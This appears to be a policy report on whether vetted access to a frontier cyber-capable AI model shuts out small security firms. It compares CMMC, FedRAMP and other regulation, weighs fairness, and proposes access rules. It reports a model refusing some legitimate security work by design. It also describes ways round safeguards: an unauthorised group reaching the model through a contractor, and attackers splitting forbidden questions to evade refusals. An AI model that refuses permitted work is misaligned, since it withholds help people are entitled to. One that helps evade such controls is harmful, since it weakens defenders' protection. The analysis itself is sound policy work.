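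By SBA's figures, a firm that could assess itself instead of using an outside assessor would still pay about $388,600, or 65% of the full $593,800. Spread over the three years that a certificate normally lasts, the full cost is about $198,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with annual sales of $2 million and 0.1% for a firm with sales of $200 million, although a larger network would cost more to secure.

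Newcomers also have to buy the systems, train their staff and pass the assessment before they can bid for their first defence contract, which they may not win. An established supplier on a cost-reimbursement contract, by contrast, may be able to charge some of its security spending to the government. CSIS concludes that this favours incumbents whose networks already comply. Large contractors added to the problem by asking small subcontractors for the higher level of certification even when their work involved no sensitive information, in case it did later.

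There were also too few assessors. ExecutiveGov reported that by late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations, while about 80,000 contractors needed certification at the level for sensitive information. Each organisation would have had to certify about 870 contractors every three years, or more than one every working day. A long wait does more harm to a firm without a contract than to one already earning money from the Pentagon. In March 2026 GAO urged the department to plan for outside problems of this kind.

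On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the requirement. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that costs and the shortage of assessors were "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out" of defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's review then drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Firms with a complaint had the most reason to respond, so that majority is weak evidence of what contractors in general think.

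Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports on 997 of the responses, says that contractors often attributed their costs to software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also complained about assessors' fees. The security standards still apply during the pause, so small suppliers still have to pay most of these costs. By late October a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options included a narrower restart, which the department had not approved.

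The case helps show where the costs arise, but it is much weaker evidence of how they affect a market. The Pentagon stopped before the main requirement took effect, so nobody can count the firms it would have driven out.

### FedRAMP and the need for a sponsor

FedRAMP, the programme under which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, has run since 2011. Under the original process, a provider paid an independent assessor to examine its service and then needed the government to authorise it. A joint board of three departments authorised some services directly. It gave priority partly to services that agencies already used, a criterion that newcomers' products could not meet. Other providers had to find an agency willing to sponsor them.

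GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) asked 13 providers, three of them small businesses, what approval had cost. Eight gave figures, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. One small business spent $3 million. The figures are hard to compare, however, because that firm counted its staff, contractors, assessor and infrastructure changes, whereas another provider reported $367,000 for the assessor alone. The data show that a small firm could face a bill in the millions, but the firms were too few and their methods too different to show how cost varied with size.

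Providers also needed an agency to sponsor them, which money alone could not secure. Four of the providers, two of them small, told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor. Agencies said they wanted to use a product but did not want the work of sponsoring it. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored from 2020 to 2022, and other agencies could then rely on much of the same work. In April 2023 the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorisations for about 300 approved services, or roughly five for each service. The first agency therefore bore most of the cost of work that also benefited several others, and some agencies never sponsored anything.

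A large provider could get around this more easily because it was more likely to have an existing contract with an agency and staff who could do some of the agency's work. A start-up with a better product had to persuade an official to spend scarce money on a supplier the agency had never used.

By late 2024, final FedRAMP authorisation was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A new service that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP (2025). Only a little over 350 services had completed it in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting, and the programme had planned to finish 50 that year. Many providers had also built a separate version of their product for the government, which FedRAMP acknowledged was often worse and more expensive than the commercial one.

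This evidence doesn't prove that the programme entrenched incumbents, because no one has compared similar providers that did and did not find a sponsor, and the published totals count services without breaking them down by firm size. The barrier was also incomplete, since nine agencies told the White House budget office in early fiscal 2023 that they were using services without approval. But newcomers faced a three-year wait, a cost that could reach millions and a sponsor with little reason to help, which together are about as strong as any obstacles documented for a safety programme.

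### How FedRAMP got faster

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, announced FedRAMP 20x, a new process that requires no sponsor. It relies more on automated checks of measurable security outcomes and less on written descriptions. By August GSA estimated that authorisation took about five weeks instead of more than a year, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). GSA (2025) counted 114 authorisations in the fiscal year by July, more than twice the total for the whole previous year.

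Most of that improvement came from changes in how FedRAMP ran its old process. Over the full fiscal year, it completed 131 authorisations under the old process and 13 under the new one. It had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board had allowed reviewers to focus on giving agencies the information they needed to judge a risk instead of trying to eliminate every risk themselves. An approval programme can therefore shorten its queue considerably by adding reviewers and narrowing the review, before it redesigns the process. The five-week figure also covers the government's final review and excludes the months a provider spends preparing.

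Removing the sponsor requirement did more to change who applied. In the first trial of the new process, the largest group of applicants sold software that helps organisations manage risk and compliance, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* credits the lack of a sponsor requirement with letting them apply. In January 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0023 Rev5 Program Certifications (No Sponsor Required)* proposed a temporary exception to the old process as well, for providers that had done most of the work but could not find a sponsor because agencies lacked the budget. That route opened in August, and the old process will close to new applicants in June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

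The new process opened to all providers in August 2026. By early November, seven services held its new entry-level certificate and nearly 100 more had started (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Perplexity, an AI search company founded in 2022, was the first to earn a full certificate at the most common level. It is new to government work but not a small firm. AI companies also had help that others lacked, because FedRAMP had published criteria for prioritizing AI services in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later (FedRAMP, 2026).

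It will be hard to tell whether certified newcomers win customers, because in July 2026 the programme stopped publishing how many agencies had reused each authorisation. That count was the nearest thing to a public measure of their success.

### Cement, drugs and banks

The best-known estimate of how a safety or environmental rule can protect incumbents comes from the cement industry. Cement is heavy and expensive to transport, so each region of the United States depends on a few nearby plants, and one new plant can change prices for all the buyers around it. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments tightened pollution controls and made it harder to get permission to build.

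The economist Stephen Ryan studied how the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments affected the cement industry in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012). He had data on when firms opened, closed or expanded plants, but not on what this cost them. He therefore estimated how firms behaved in different market conditions before and after 1990, then calculated which costs would have made that behaviour profitable. The main change after the amendments was a significant rise in the entry costs that a firm cannot recover if it later leaves. Fewer firms entered as a result, and Ryan estimates that cement buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion.

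Ryan found that an ordinary cost estimate gets even the direction of the rule's effect on incumbents wrong. Such an estimate adds up what existing plants spend on compliance and concludes that the rule hurt them, but it ignores the competitors that never entered the market. A plant that spends $1 million on filters can still gain overall if the same rule stops a rival from opening nearby.

The amendments applied to every cement market in the country at the same time, so Ryan compares the years before 1990 with the years after. Anything else that made entry more expensive in the 1990s would appear in his estimate as an effect of the amendments. The estimated loss also leaves out the value of cleaner air, which was the purpose of the amendments and may well be worth more than the loss.

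Drug approval is closer to AI in one respect, because regulators worry about what a product will do to people once it is on sale. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before they could sell it. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Using the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size, he predicted that there would have been almost no fall without the law.

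Smaller companies suffered most. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that research productivity fell dramatically at smaller drug firms after regulation tightened. The largest firms lost much less, and they more than made up for it with increased sales from weaker competition. The same pattern appears in cement, where a rule that raises every firm's costs leaves the biggest firms better off.

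How much of this the law caused is still debatable. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not have the American law, though by less. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. Some of the missing drugs would not have worked, so a lower count is partly what Congress intended.

*Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a national survey of community banks to compare compliance costs by bank size. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of 8.7% of their non-interest expenses on compliance, compared with 2.9% for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. At that rate, a small bank with $3 million in non-interest expenses would spend about $260,000 on compliance, roughly the salaries of two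 or three people, and it could not easily hire a compliance officer half-time.

The threefold gap in compliance costs comes from the banks' own estimates, and a manager who spends one day a week on regulation may misjudge the cost. The survey is also not evidence that compliance drove any bank out of business. After the financial crisis of 2008, the number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year to almost none, and many people blamed new regulation. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich used data from 1976 to 2013 to model banks' decisions to enter the market. They estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. By that estimate, compliance costs explain at most a quarter of the decline.

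### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a privacy law that regulators began to enforce in May 2018. Economists have studied it closely because it is the best recent example of a single rule taking effect on one day in a fast-changing digital industry.

Websites use outside technology vendors to show advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Under GDPR, a website can be liable for what its vendors do with personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

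The study measures concentration by summing the squares of vendors' market shares, so large vendors count for more. Concentration rose 17%, about as much as it would if a market of seven equal vendors lost one. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook. This could happen even if the big companies gained no websites, as long as they lost fewer than their smaller competitors did.

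By the end of 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. The effect persisted only in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Websites may have dropped unfamiliar vendors in a hurry and taken them back once enforcement looked milder than they had feared. If so, how much business small vendors lost for good depended less on the text of the law than on how strictly their customers expected regulators to enforce it.

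The study counts websites, not revenue, so a vendor that kept its customers but earned less from each would look unharmed. The recovery also would not have helped a small vendor that closed in the summer of 2018, even if another small vendor took its place in the figures.

Mobile apps did worse under GDPR. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. By modelling the market with and without GDPR, they estimated that the law reduces both app use and the value of apps to consumers by about a third in the long run.

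That last estimate is large, even though most of the apps that disappeared had few users, because it depends mainly on the apps that never appeared. Nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so halving the number of new apps removes some future successes along with many failures. Similarly, an excluded start-up might have been one of the few that mattered, and a list of existing firms would not show the loss.

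The main weakness is the lack of a good comparison group. A developer in India or Brazil whose app is available in Europe must also comply, so there was no large set of similar apps that the law didn't cover. Other changes to the app store in 2018 could account for part of the fall. The figures are also for apps rather than companies, so a big developer that deleted 20 neglected apps would add 20 exits without any firm leaving the market.

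### Medium-sized firms can have the heaviest burden

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, tested the usual assumption that compliance always costs the smallest firms the most relative to their size. It combined records of the jobs at individual workplaces across the American economy with descriptions of the tasks each job involves, to estimate how much of firms' wage bills went on complying with regulation between 2002 and 2014.

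Workplaces spent an average of 1.34% of their wages on compliance. This share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees, then fell. The smallest workplaces therefore spent a smaller share than medium-sized ones, whereas a simple fixed cost would have taken up a larger share of their wages.

Exemptions are a likely reason that regulation can burden mid-sized firms most. Many American rules on employment, health insurance and pollution apply only to firms above a certain size, so a firm with ten employees is exempt. A firm with 500 must follow nearly all of them but cannot spread the cost as widely as one with 50,000. California's AI law could similarly place the greatest burden on developers just above its revenue threshold.

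This is good evidence against the claim that regulation in general crushes the smallest firms. It is weaker evidence on whether one particular rule keeps newcomers out. The estimate covers only existing workplaces, so it misses founders who looked at the rules and gave up. Its main measure counts employees' time but not fees for outside lawyers and assessors, whom small firms are more likely to need because they have no specialists of their own. It would therefore miss most of FedRAMP's costs. Finally, vetting programmes rarely exempt small applicants, and exempting them would make little sense, since a small firm can misuse a dangerous capability as easily as a large one.

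### When approval helps a newcomer

A certificate can convince customers that it is safe to buy from an unknown firm, which can't rely on its name as a well-known firm can.

In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2015), Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus measured how sales were affected by a badge that eBay's British site gives to sellers who meet its service standards. They compared nearly identical listings by the same seller with and without the badge, so that differences between sellers or products would not distort the result. The badge increased sales, most of all for sellers with a short record. The effect was also larger where few other sellers had a badge and where competition was strong.

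Sellers on eBay risked little by applying, and the site awarded the badge automatically based on past sales. A badge that cost $3 million and took three years to get would have helped far fewer newcomers. The eBay badge still required some record of good service, so complete beginners had to manage without it for a while.

FedRAMP can work in the same way for a firm that is approved. In fiscal 2025 agencies issued 350 new authorisations for services that another agency or the programme had already approved. An unknown provider would have struggled to persuade each of those agencies to inspect its security separately. Such a firm may be better off with a single demanding approval than with no approval process, because cautious customers would otherwise each run their own checks or buy from an established provider such as Microsoft.

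Clear rules help too. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern studied the American approval of high-risk medical devices, such as heart implants. The first company to submit a new type of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than those that followed it. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. Waits shortened once the regulator published guidelines for that type of device, which suggests that officials had been slow because nobody had settled what counted as good evidence. Small firms were less likely to go first, probably because they could not afford the wait. By the same reasoning, keeping the White House's framework for reviewing AI models secret probably hurts small developers with unusual models most.

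### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nearly all these rules apply to producers, such as cement companies and drug makers, which must satisfy a regulator before they can sell their products. An AI access restriction applies to users, who lose only one of their tools and can usually go on selling what they make, as a bank could without Mythos. The comparison with cement is therefore closest for the few firms whose product depends on the restricted model, such as those that sell simulated attacks, and for developers that must satisfy safety laws before releasing a model.

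How long a rule lasts and what an excluded firm can do in the meantime also differ.

| Rule | Who has to comply | How long the barrier lasted | What an excluded firm could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC outside assessment | Defence suppliers | Suspended before the main phase began | Sell to civilian customers |
| FedRAMP's original process | Cloud providers | More than a decade | Sell to private companies |
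| Clean Air Act amendments | Cement plants | Permanent | Buy an existing plant |
| 1962 drug law | Drug makers | Permanent | License its drug to a larger company |
| GDPR | Firms that handle Europeans' data | Permanent, but the rise in vendor concentration mostly faded within seven months | Stop using personal data, or leave Europe |
| Vetted access to Mythos models | Users of the model | Six months until individuals could apply for defensive use | Use public or open-weight models, which are weaker at building attacks |

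AI vetting looks mild in cost and delay. Anthropic charges no fee and aims to decide on middle-tier applications within two weeks, though it has been running late. FedRAMP authorization could take a new cloud provider more than 50 times as long as that target. The halving of new apps and the collapse in new drugs are therefore poor forecasts for a process that most applicants can finish in a month. However, a security start-up may have to repeat the process for every new service, and restricting each new model could keep renewing a barrier that would otherwise have faded, as GDPR's did.

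The need for a sponsor applies to AI more directly than any of the numbers do. To become one of the US government's trusted partners, a firm may need an AI developer to nominate it, much as a cloud provider once needed an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP suggests that good products will fail to find a sponsor when sponsoring burdens the sponsor and mostly benefits others. It also suggests that the problem is fixable, since unfamiliar kinds of firms applied as soon as the requirement ended.

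The older cases are too reassuring in one respect. The officials who delayed a cloud service and the regulator that turned down a drug did not sell competing products, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products while deciding which security firms may build on their models. None of the studies of cement, drugs, banks or data protection measures what happens when the body that grants approval also competes with the applicant.

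## Is there a good safety reason to admit large organisations first?

A developer that competes with some of its applicants may still have a sound safety reason for admitting large organisations first. It can vet only so many applicants at once, and large organisations may protect more people, keep their access more secure and be easier to hold to account. These arguments have some merit, but most are reasons to favour organisations with good security or widely used software, which are not always large.

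Security policy researchers call it differential access when defenders get better tools than attackers can. For low-risk capabilities, a developer promotes access by opening the model to everyone and perhaps subsidising defenders who adopt it. For riskier ones, it manages access in tiers. The maker of a major operating system might get nearly the full model, while a start-up or security researcher gets a more limited version and everyone else gets a model with the ordinary safeguards. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few defenders, though it can still run the model for others. Project Glasswing began close to denial by default, and Anthropic moved to managed tiers in October.

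This approach ranks defenders by how much of society depends on them and by how safely and quickly they could use the model. Apple scores highly on both. A water utility is just as important but may have decades-old equipment and no staff who understand AI. It puts Apple and the utility near the front of the queue, so it does not simply favour the largest organisations. Independent researchers come later because there are many of them and they are hard to supervise.

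### Time to vet applicants

Suppose a thorough review takes 16 hours of staff time. Reviewing 100,000 applicants would then take 1.6 million hours, a year's work for about 900 people. If one review of a large organisation covers 75 users, it takes about 13 minutes per user, compared with more than three hours per user for a five-person firm. A developer therefore gets more defenders working sooner by starting with large organisations.

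In April, a shortage of reviewers was a better reason to admit large organisations first than it is now. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, its lowest tier, within two days, so a shortage no longer justifies excluding many applicants from that tier. It still matters for Red Team Access, where Anthropic is behind schedule.

A shortage of reviewers limits how many applicants a developer can admit, but it isn't a reason to admit large organisations first, because the developer could take applicants in order of arrival or draw lots. When places are scarce and the criteria are vague, applicants with good contacts have an advantage unrelated to safety. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company with a government affairs department can do that more easily than a volunteer can.

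### People protected by each admission

The best argument for Glasswing's early choice of members is that their security affects many people. Anthropic estimates that an attack on most of the members it added in June could affect more than 100 million people, all of whom benefit when those members fix their software.

But the benefit depends on how many more flaws an organisation repairs because it has the model, as well as on its number of users. Suppose a large company's program has 100 million users and 100 serious flaws. Its engineers would find 90 of them with public models and 95 with Mythos. A volunteer project has 30 million users and also has 100 serious flaws. The volunteers would find 10 without Mythos and 60 with it. Multiplying extra flaws by users gives 500 million for the company and 1.5 billion for the volunteers, so admitting the volunteers would do three times as much good.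 The calculation assumes that the volunteers can repair what they find, which is doubtful because some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Volunteers maintain a lot of code that large companies depend on. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, advanced security tools used to be a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and maintainers had to manage alone. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, was not part of Glasswing. According to Liverton Security, a second-hand source, he complained that the first group left out many projects the internet is built on.

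A developer can help open-source projects without giving anyone access to its model. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, on top of those it found for partners, and had rated 6,202 of them serious. Human checking was the slow part. Reviewers had checked only 1,752 (28%) of the serious reports, of which about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

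The benefits of admitting a large company also reach outsiders only if the company shares what it learns. Anthropic at first required Glasswing members to keep their findings confidential, at the members' request, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. This requirement weakened the case for choosing members by their reach. Critics said it left smaller organisations exposed, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop a company from warning others. Anthropic then let members share findings with other firms, governments, maintainers and the public, provided they disclosed them responsibly.

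### Theft and insiders

Accounts can be stolen, so a developer has good reason to prefer organisations with strong security. However, the best-known leak of Mythos Preview did not come through a small customer. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release in April. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks.

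The leak shows that a short list of approved organisations is not enough to prevent leaks, because every organisation has contractors, and large ones usually have more. It does not show whether large or small members are safer, since no Glasswing member is known to have caused it.

Surveys cannot settle the question either. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees). Large businesses receive more malicious email and are probably better at noticing attacks, and the survey counts only those that firms identified. They were also better prepared, since 76% had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses.

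An organisation's risk of having a login stolen depends on how many users it has as well as how well each account is protected. Suppose each user at a large company has a 0.1% chance per year of having their login stolen, and each user at a small firm has a 1% chance. If the thefts are independent, a company with 75 users has a 7% chance of at least one theft in a year, and a firm with five users has a 5% chance. The small firm is slightly safer overall, even though each of its users is ten times as likely to lose a login. But 15 such firms, with 75 users between them, would have a 53% chance of at least one theft. A developer that wants as many defenders as possible for a given risk should therefore prefer the large company, but it has little reason to reject a single small applicant because of its size.

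Security requirements could remove much of this difference. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants of every size to attest to the same controls, including phishing-resistant logins and limits on outgoing network traffic. Such assurances can be wrong, as the Pentagon found with its contractors. A listed company's auditors and regulators give a developer some outside evidence that a new firm lacks, so it is fair to ask the new firm for more proof, which it may be able to supply.

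### Who can be held to account

If an approved user causes harm, a large company can pay damages that would bankrupt a five-person firm, so size does matter for compensation.

An organisation's size matters less for deterrence. Prosecutors can charge a tester who misuses the model, whoever employs them. The owner of a small firm could also lose their livelihood, while a bank's shareholders would pay its fine. Anthropic keeps records of nearly all members' use, so it can trace misuse at a firm of any size. It might find a large customer harder to discipline, because suspending one could cost it millions of dollars a year, though this is only an inference from its incentives.

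### The organisations with the weakest defences

Small organisations often have the greatest need for help. *Cyber risk in 2026* (Moschetta and Winslow, 2026) reports a World Economic Forum survey in which 46% of small organisations said they had too little security expertise, compared with 29% of large ones. The share was 51% among non-governmental organisations and 57% in the public sector. A bad attack also costs small organisations more per employee. In the British survey, the most disruptive breach cost at least £4,000 in the worst 5% of cases at micro and small firms, and at least £10,000 at medium and large ones. Those minimums work out to £800 per employee at a firm of five and £40 at a firm of 250.

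But an organisation without security staff would get little from direct access to Mythos. Computing reported that at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with plenty of engineers, the model raised many false alarms that people had to check. A clinic would be better off if its software suppliers and security contractor had the model. About 44% of British micro businesses already use an outside security provider. Protecting weak organisations is therefore a reason to admit the firms that serve them, including small specialists that understand rural water systems or dental records software.

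Getting better at finding flaws also does not prevent many of the attacks that small organisations face. Of the British businesses that reported a breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away a password or money. RUSI warns that concern about frontier models may draw attention away from basic measures such as secure logins.

### What small organisations would get under other policies

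The realistic alternatives to vetting are general release, a public model that refuses risky requests from everyone, and no release. Suppose a clinic uses a program with a serious flaw. The program's maker needs two months with a Mythos-class model to find and fix the flaw, and the clinic needs another month to install the fix. An attacker needs half a month to build an attack by using such a model or studying the published fix.

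Under general release, the attacker is ready after half a month and the clinic is safe after three months, so the clinic is exposed for two and a half months. If the maker gets the model six months before the attacker does, the attacker first learns of the flaw from the repair, and the clinic is exposed for only half a month.

| Policy | Small firms that want to use the model | Users of the software | Clinic's exposure |
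|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Have the same model as large competitors | Repairs and attacks start together | 2.5 months |
| Refusals for everyone | Face the same limits as large competitors | Makers get less help with repairs | At least 2.5 months if the attacker gets past the refusals |
| Vetted access, with the maker admitted | Fall behind admitted competitors | Repairs start first | 0.5 months |
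| Vetted access, with the maker excluded | Fall behind admitted competitors | Repairs wait for wider release | 2.5 months |
| No release | Are level with other customers but behind the developer | No repairs, unless the developer looks for flaws itself | 2.5 months, once someone else releases a similar model |

Vetted access protects the clinic best in this example, but only if the developer admits the maker of the program. If the maker is too small or obscure for anyone to notice, its customers do no better than under general release. The head start also depends on keeping the model secure. If an attacker stole it after one month, the clinic would be exposed for a month and a half. The table leaves out an advantage of general release. Many more people would look for flaws, including in programs that no selection committee had heard of.

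Refusals apply to large and small customers alike, but they hinder honest users more reliably than skilled attackers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that the model might refuse some legitimate security work. Earlier, in late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets, according to Anthropic's account, which RUSI cites.

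Withholding the model postpones the danger without reducing it, unless the developer uses the time to find flaws and report them. Anthropic's search of open-source code shows that a developer can do this. But to find flaws in a company's private code, the developer needs the company's cooperation, and the company still has to write the fix.

Most small organisations will never want to run a simulated attack. For them, vetted access is probably the best of these policies if their suppliers get it early. Small security firms would do better under general release, and they bear most of the burden of restrictions that protect everyone else.

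### When is the remaining disadvantage fair?

Suppose five experienced testers leave a large security company and start their own firm. After eight months it applies for Red Team Access. The firm itself has no accreditation, hasn't been credited with finding a flaw, and doesn't meet Anthropic's one-year minimum, so Anthropic gives it Defense Access instead. Its largest competitor, where the founders used to work, has had Mythos since April.

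If the firm waits, it will reach its first anniversary in four months, and Anthropic's two approvals will take about three more weeks. If each founder needs $6,000 a month to live on, the wait will cost roughly $140,000, less whatever the firm can earn with public models. The firm may be able to get in sooner by using Defense Access to check whether suspected flaws are real. A single credited flaw in its name would let it apply again before the anniversary.

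In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed two tests for inequalities. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same ability and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The difference principle allows inequalities of income and power only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Rawls meant these tests for a society's main institutions, not for every company's choice of customers, but they are relevant here because two companies and a government control tools that a whole profession may come to need.

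The firm has a good complaint about equality of opportunity. Its testers are as skilled as they were a year ago, when they would have had access through their old employer. The rule also favours founders with savings or rich parents, who can afford to wait for access, while others may have to go back to their old jobs.

Under the difference principle, the people who matter most are the worst-off, such as poor patients whose clinic could lose their records or close for a week after an attack. The founders are skilled professionals and far from the worst-off. The one-year rule helps those patients if it keeps out criminals with newly registered companies. But it fails the test if Anthropic could protect the patients equally well by checking the testers themselves, because the clinic might then also be able to hire a cheaper firm with the best tools.

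Rawls ranked equality of opportunity above the difference principle. He allowed unequal opportunity only where it improves the opportunities of those who have less, so safer clinics would not be enough to justify the rule. Anthropic could reply that it would not release the model at all without strict vetting, and that a new firm is better off getting access in its second year than never. That is a reasonable defence of vetting in general, but to defend the one-year rule, Anthropic would have to show that it could not safely release the model without that rule.

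Republican philosophers, in a tradition that Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s, hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that never happens. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The five-person firm can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic, which also sells security products, would again decide. Anthropic's published criteria limit its power somewhat, but Anthropic itself judges whether a member has broken its policies. The large competitor also depends on Anthropic, but it can threaten to take a valuable contract elsewhere.

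This concern does not justify general release, because a clinic is also at someone else's mercy when a criminal locks its files. A republican therefore has reason to want attackers denied access.

The theories agree about some refusals and disagree about others, as these variations on the case show.

| What happens to the firm | Equality of opportunity | Difference principle | Republican view |
|---|---|---|---|
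| A reviewer turns it down because nobody has heard of it | Unfair | Unfair, if nobody is safer as a result | Unfair |
| It lacks a necessary security control that it can afford, and an independent body hears appeals | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| It is too new under a published rule, and an independent body hears appeals | Unfair to founders who cannot afford to wait | Fair if no other rule would protect the worst-off better | Mostly fair |
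| The developer admits it as a favour and can remove it at will | Fair | Fair | Unfair |

Anthropic's actual rule is closest to the third case, but it has no known independent appeal. The quicker route for people credited with finding a flaw makes the rule fairer, because the founders can shorten their wait by showing skill.

The five founders have a better complaint if their former employer joined through Glasswing, because Glasswing members went straight into the top tier in October. The founders had to meet the rules for Red Team Access. A large security company would probably have met those rules easily, but as a Glasswing member it didn't have to.

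## Which access rules would limit entrenchment and keep the safety benefit?

The five founders would have had less reason to complain if Anthropic had judged them on their own records and applied the same rules to their former employer. Neither change would require Anthropic to accept riskier applicants. Most other proposals for fairer access add some risk or cost, and they differ in who bears it.

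### Fairer admission

If a developer publishes its criteria for access, applicants don't have to guess what they are, and publishing them takes almost no work. The criteria are harder for fraudsters to exploit if they require evidence that a reviewer can confirm with someone other than the applicant.

A published deadline helps a small firm plan, but a company can change a voluntary one whenever it likes. Under its older scheme, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. When the three tiers opened in October, it raised the target to seven. By December the target was two days again, but only for Defense Access. A binding deadline needs a penalty for missing it. Approving overdue applications automatically would be dangerous, but a developer could owe those applicants usage credits, which would give it a reason to hire more reviewers.

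Anthropic already lets approved users contest requests that its safeguards blocked by mistake. They can report these on a form, and Anthropic's staff review each block, according to an email that Fintable (2026) reproduces. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects, however, can only reapply to Anthropic.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for outside appeals. People can appeal an online platform's moderation decision to a certified independent body. They pay at most a nominal fee and the platform bears most of the cost, but the platform does not have to follow the ruling. An appeal body for AI access could see confidential evidence that the developer withholds from the applicant. It might also overrule a sound security judgement, so it would need its own security experts.

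Individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers at either company. The founders' problem would have been solved if testers could get personal approval and keep it when they changed jobs. The US Defense Department tried something similar in 2016, when it invited the public to look for flaws in some of its websites. More than 1,400 people registered through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and found 138 valid flaws for about $150,000. The department estimated that a conventional audit would have cost more than $1 million. The trial is good evidence that outsiders can be useful, but weaker evidence that they can be trusted with a model that writes attacks.

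Individual approval also favours people whose work is public. After being approved under Anthropic's older scheme, AppSec Santa concluded that security flaws credited to the applicant, published write-ups and conference talks seemed to count. Someone who did confidential work would need a former client to vouch for it.

### Restricting answers instead of models

A developer can release a model to everyone and require verification only for its riskiest answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains how this could work, with the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can also split one forbidden question into many that look innocent. The text alone does not show who is asking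 or why, so the system needs evidence from outside the conversation.

It would work in four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge by topic and risk. In biology, basic facts might stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate.
2. While the model writes an answer, the system checks whether the answer belongs to one of these categories.
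3. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has the necessary credential.
4. If the user lacks it, the system refuses and names the verification that would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases it can keep a more detailed record or send the answer for review first.

The second step is the hardest to build. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which is very secure because the lower-access models never contain the dangerous knowledge. But the developer might have to maintain dozens of models. A filter outside the model is more practical and already in use. However, developers keep filters small so they run quickly, and a small filter can miss dangerous output from a more capable model.

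Wybitul also proposes storing each sensitive topic in its own small part of the model, called an expert module. The developer would first remove the knowledge from the main model, then train a new model so that training on a topic changes only that topic's module. The system would check the user's credentials whenever a module switched on. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module off would also lose access to its knowledge. Nobody had tested this design when he proposed it.

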